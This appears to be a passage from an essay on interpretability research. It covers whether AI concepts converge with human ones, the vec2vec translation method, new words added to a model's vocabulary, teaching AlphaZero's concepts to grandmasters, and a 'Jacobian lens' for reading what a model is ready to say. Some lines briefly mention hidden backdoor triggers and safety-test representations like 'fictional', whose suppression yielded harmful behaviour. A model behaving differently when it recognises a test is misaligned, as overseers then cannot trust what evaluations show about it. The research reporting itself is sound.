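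Text written by language models still depends on human writing, because those models learned from it. Rogers says such text can teach a form, such as how to write a summary, but can't supply new facts or new patterns of language. The warm start fits this account well, because Claude's summaries taught the verbalizer what a description should look like, using words Claude had learned from human writing.

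When Sutton spoke to Patel in September 2025, he was undecided about whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the lesson. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor without using human games.

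An explainer whose readers are people cannot do without human data as AlphaZero did. The closest equivalent is an autoencoder trained without the warm start, and in some runs it produced garbled text that the reconstructor could use but people could not read. However, Steinhardt proposes rewarding an explainer for improving people's predictions, which would let it learn from experience in Sutton's sense, by trying things and seeing what works. It would still learn from people, but from how well they predict with its explanations rather than from what they have written.

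Supporters of the bitter lesson can fairly say that no researcher drew up a list of concepts for these descriptions, as researchers did for the library of 33,732 labels in Steerling-8B. The same general recipe has worked on models from several companies. More computation brought out specific facts that the warm-started verbalizers had missed, and the result was more useful than sparse autoencoders in the auditing game. Researchers did design the warm start, the penalty and the prompts, but these choices are about how the system should learn, so they resemble the design of convolution more than the rules in Stockfish.

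People who consider explanation an exception to the bitter lesson can fairly say that training on reconstruction relied on word meanings that came from human text, and that it gradually made the writing worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably turn the descriptions into a code, although they haven't seen this happen in runs with a warm start. More computation made human knowledge unnecessary in chess, but here it makes the text harder to keep readable, so a much larger system might need a stronger penalty, a better judge or regular tests with readers.

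R2 is right about vocabulary, but it doesn't follow that people have to do the explaining. Billions of people had already supplied the vocabulary for other purposes, and a general method used it. That vocabulary may not be large enough, though. The best of these autoencoders leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be detail that would not fit into a few hundred words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some may also be information that a model uses but cannot put into language, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it.

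## Model concepts for which people have no word

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation only in words that people already use. This hardly matters if capable models have much the same concepts as people. But if a model relies on distinctions that nobody has drawn, the closest word will be somewhat wrong, and more human text won't supply a better one. So it matters whether models' concepts become more or less like ours as the models improve.

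### Reasons to expect shared concepts

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gave one of the best-known arguments for convergence in a series of posts in the early 2020s. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners end up with many of the same ones. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about it that affects objects a metre away. Keeping track of those numbers would help both a physicist and a neural network learn to predict these effects. Wentworth expects the same of everyday concepts such as "tree".

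If he is right, the claim that computation does not supply human concepts (R2) is partly false. A network that learned enough about the world would develop many of our concepts without copying them from us, but it would still not have our words for them.

Chess offers a fairly clean test of whether a model develops human concepts without learning them from people, because AlphaZero learned without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Finding human concepts in language models is weaker evidence, since they learn from human writing. Chess may also make shared concepts more likely than other domains do, because the rules are the same for people and models and largely determine what is worth noticing.

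In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that models approach a shared statistical picture of that reality as they become more capable. The evidence comes from comparing which items two models place close together. Suppose researchers give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the two lists for an item share three entries, the overlap is 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap tends to rise as models improve.

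*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) identified two faults in scores of this kind. Some measures rise with the width of a network even when there is no similarity to detect. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both faults by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. They then found little evidence that the overall arrangement of items converges, but models still matched in which items were close neighbours. They call the weaker claim that models converge on close neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)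 reports that even among close neighbours, models increasingly match in which items are near each other but not in how far apart those items are.

Researchers still disagree about convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend toward convergence, so the overall arrangement may still be converging. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between models. Interpretability doesn't require that inference, only enough shared structure to match a model's concepts to ours.

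### Matching vocabularies by their geometry

In the example of the four clusters and four words, comparing distances could replace labels if the network organised its concepts much as people do. Even a rough match can be enough. Suppose a model has three concepts, A, B and C, and people have judged how different three things are:

| Model's concepts | Distance | Human concepts | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
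| A and B | 1 | dog and wolf | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | dog and car | 9 |
| B and C | 4.5 | wolf and car | 10 |

The units differ, but in each set one concept is far from the other two, so C must be "car". A is closer to C than B is, and dogs are closer to cars than wolves are, so A is "dog" and B is "wolf". The matching works without exact distances, as long as we know that A and B are each other's nearest neighbours and that C's nearest neighbour is A. This kind of agreement survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues.

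In the same example, if people had judged wolves to be slightly more similar to cars than dogs are, the method would have swapped "dog" and "wolf" but left "car" in place. Matching by geometry is therefore better at broad categories than at fine distinctions. A larger vocabulary helps, because every concept then has many neighbours to fix its position.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University applied this idea to text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole passages for purposes such as search. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's from a collection of each, with no information about which embeddings represent the same text. It is trained so that translated embeddings resemble real ones from the second model, translating them back returns roughly the originals, and embeddings that were close together stay close. Many translations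 were close to the embedding that the second model gives the same text. This suggests that shared structure can be enough to align two models, at least when both learned from human text for similar purposes.

Naming a model's concepts this way requires that one of the two vocabularies be human and that researchers measure its geometry. They could ask people to judge how similar each pair of concepts is. At five seconds per pair, 1,000 concepts (499,500 pairs) would take about 700 hours. The 33,732 concepts in Steerling-8B's library would take about 790,000 hours, unless researchers measured only a sample of the pairs. Researchers could also use brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* tests whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge, such as scale, also bring language models closer to human brain activity. By far the easiest option is to use the geometry of a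 language model trained on human writing as a substitute for human geometry.

Researchers could not learn from any of these sources that a concept has no human counterpart. A translator like vec2vec maps every vector to some output, so if B were a distinction that people had never made, the method would still assign it the closest available word, perhaps "wolf". Researchers would notice the mismatch only if they used that word to predict the model's behaviour and the predictions failed.

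### Reasons to expect a gap

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture about how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. According to the conjecture, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models then become easier to interpret as their concepts get crisper. Olah had found, for instance, that the image network InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to us.

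The recovery is based on Olah's experience with real networks, but the later fall was a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019. Hubinger suggested that the fall might not happen if the overseer were a person assisted by AI systems, since the assistants' understanding could grow along with the models.

One chess network appears to represent human concepts less clearly in its later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Their best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% of the time by layer 15 of 18 (guessing would score 50%). Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human as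 it becomes more capable.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which compared layers within one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. Later layers have to produce an output, and they may drop information that earlier layers have already used. Probes trained on standard chess were also less accurate on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Accuracy for knights on secure advanced squares fell from 84% to 72%. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, so its representation of these concepts seems to depend partly on familiar positions.

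*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a product review was positive, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues warn that this name leads people to assume the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. They would give it a new name to remind people that they still have to find out how the unit's concept differs from the human one.

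Hewitt and colleagues also answer an argument they call "automatic convergence", for which they cite Sutton's essay. According to this argument, models have come to share far more of our concepts as they have grown, so further scaling should close the remaining gap. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but machines that surpass us will widen it because they will be able to do things we can't. They also mention adversarial examples, small changes to an input that alter a model's answer for no reason a person can see.

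This reply is persuasive about the direction of change but gives little indication of its size. A machine can outperform people by combining familiar concepts faster or more accurately, as Deep Blue did, so superhuman play does not prove that a program has concepts we lack.

### Adding words to a model's vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues propose neologisms, new words for concepts that only people or only models have. Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the word's numbers until the model is more likely to give the preferred responses than the rejected ones. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

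One of their new words replaced "ensure" in instructions about length, such as a request for between 600 and 1,000 words. An ordinary version of Google's Gemma never met the length limits in the test instructions, but with the new word it met them much more often.

Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. To obtain examples, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer the same request several times, each time showing it its earlier answers and telling it to give a different one. They then asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of finding the number was only about 20%, close to the 2/9 chance that the number was 5 or 7. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

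Both words are ways to give the model a human concept. In a third experiment, the researchers instead trained a word for one of the model's own concepts, what Gemma treats as good. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe. Training had never included the negated phrase, so the new word worked in combination with ordinary English. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of response and 3.2 for the second.

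The researchers learned that Gemma often gives its lowest scores to refusals, but they learned this by reading the responses and describing them in familiar terms. The new word let them refer to Gemma's standard of quality and elicit examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. A computer can create thousands of such words, and people would then have to learn what each one means.

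### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas absent from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Been Kim worked on both this study and the proposal for new words.

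The team first looked for layers that might contain something new. It ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857. In layer 23, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions showed no such difference, so the extra directions probably don't come just from AlphaZero's positions being more varied.

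The team then took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates two very strong versions is likely to be an advanced one. In each position AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The team compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, looking for a direction v that was more active along the chosen line. If zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one, the problem is to

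minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The chosen line gives (2, 5) and then (4, 5), while the rejected line gives (1, 5) and then (1, 6). The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions, because 2 and 4 are both at least 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 5 is less than 6. Minimising the sum leaves v with few nonzero entries. As written, the conditions also allow v to be all zeros, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. For plans that prevent something, the team reversed the inequality. Nobody had to label any position or suggest what the concept might be.

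Most directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them for teachability. For each direction, it collected positions that fitted the direction and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. The team trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. A direction counted as teachable if this training improved the test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

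A second filter tested novelty. The team tried to rebuild each remaining candidate direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Of every 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

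The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation on their own. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team never named or described any of the concepts to them.

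| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. (The journal version gives the last result as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the percentages in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.) Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

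In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. Another puzzle for this concept involved an equally unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

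Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and the sample is very small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too low, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, two losses and three ties, all in whole puzzles. The average gain is still more than twice that figure.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The team admits that the grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves, though it thinks such experienced players are less prone to this. When the team taught the student network, it used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. It could also have given such positions to a second group of grandmasters. Without that comparison, the study shows that strong players' choices became closer to AlphaZero's after they saw examples, but not how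 much of this came from the particular concepts.

It is also unclear how new the concepts are. The team says that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that break the usual principles of human play, and that it is hard to state exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The concept may have no short description, or the direction may mix several ideas. Either way, the grandmasters worked from examples alone, so people can learn from an explanation that isn't in words.

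### Learning time

The search found and filtered the concepts by computation, and could have produced many more. The grandmasters could study only three or four concepts each, because each puzzle took them considerable time. R1 requires explanations to be in human concepts. If those include concepts people could learn, human learning time seems to become the limit.

If 1% of the entries in a million-entry dictionary stood for distinctions new to people, one person learning ten a week would need almost 20 years to learn them all. By then the model would be long out of date. A faster computer would find the 10,000 entries sooner, but it would not much reduce the time a person needs to learn them.

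Computation can still make better use of the time people spend learning these concepts. In the AlphaZero study, the teachability filter discarded more than 97% of the candidates before any grandmaster looked at one. A program could also pick the clearest examples, adapt them to the learner's mistakes, and put first the concepts that matter most for the question. The filter used an early version of AlphaZero as the student, but people may not be able to learn every concept that one network can learn from another. A network trained to imitate strong human players, as Maia imitates weaker ones, might be a better stand-in for human learners.

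People can also divide the work. A thousand specialists learning ten concepts each could cover the 10,000 in about a week, and everyone else could rely on them. New words might help the specialists talk to one another, as terms like "fork" and "pin" help chess players. But no single person would understand the whole model, and somebody would have to combine what the specialists know.

People need time to learn each concept, which limits how many they can learn. More computation can raise this limit but not remove it. Like the limit on how much people can read, it applies to hand-built analysis too. Learned explainers should therefore aim for the most understanding per hour of a person's attention. Search and learning could optimize for this if someone could measure it.

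### What a model can put into words

How much people would have to learn depends on how much of a model's processing falls outside ordinary language. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached this by looking for the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says now or later. For layer ℓ, it computes

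J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer for the same or a later piece of text, and E is the average over positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that extends far along the direction for "rabbit" tends to make the model say "rabbit" at some point. The average matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular context.

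When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also detected a bug in code the model was reading. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the features the model represents lie outside them. When the researchers suppressed activity along these directions, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models can report and reason with a small set of their representations, but cannot report most of their processing.

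This still leaves room for readable explanations. The small part seems to carry much of the deliberate reasoning, which is often what an auditor cares about. People can also describe much that a model can't report. Gurnee and colleagues mention representations of a word's part of speech and of the number of characters in a line of text, which are easy to state in English. Similarly, physiologists can explain how muscles keep people upright, even though people can't report how their own muscles do it.

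The lens is less useful for finding alien concepts, because it describes everything in terms of tokens in the model's vocabulary. In its basic form, it also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. If a model had a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move, the lens might show several loosely related words or nothing at all. Its readings would look much the same for a concept that people express in a phrase. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment like the one with the grandmasters, in which people study examples and then try to predict what the model will do in new ones.
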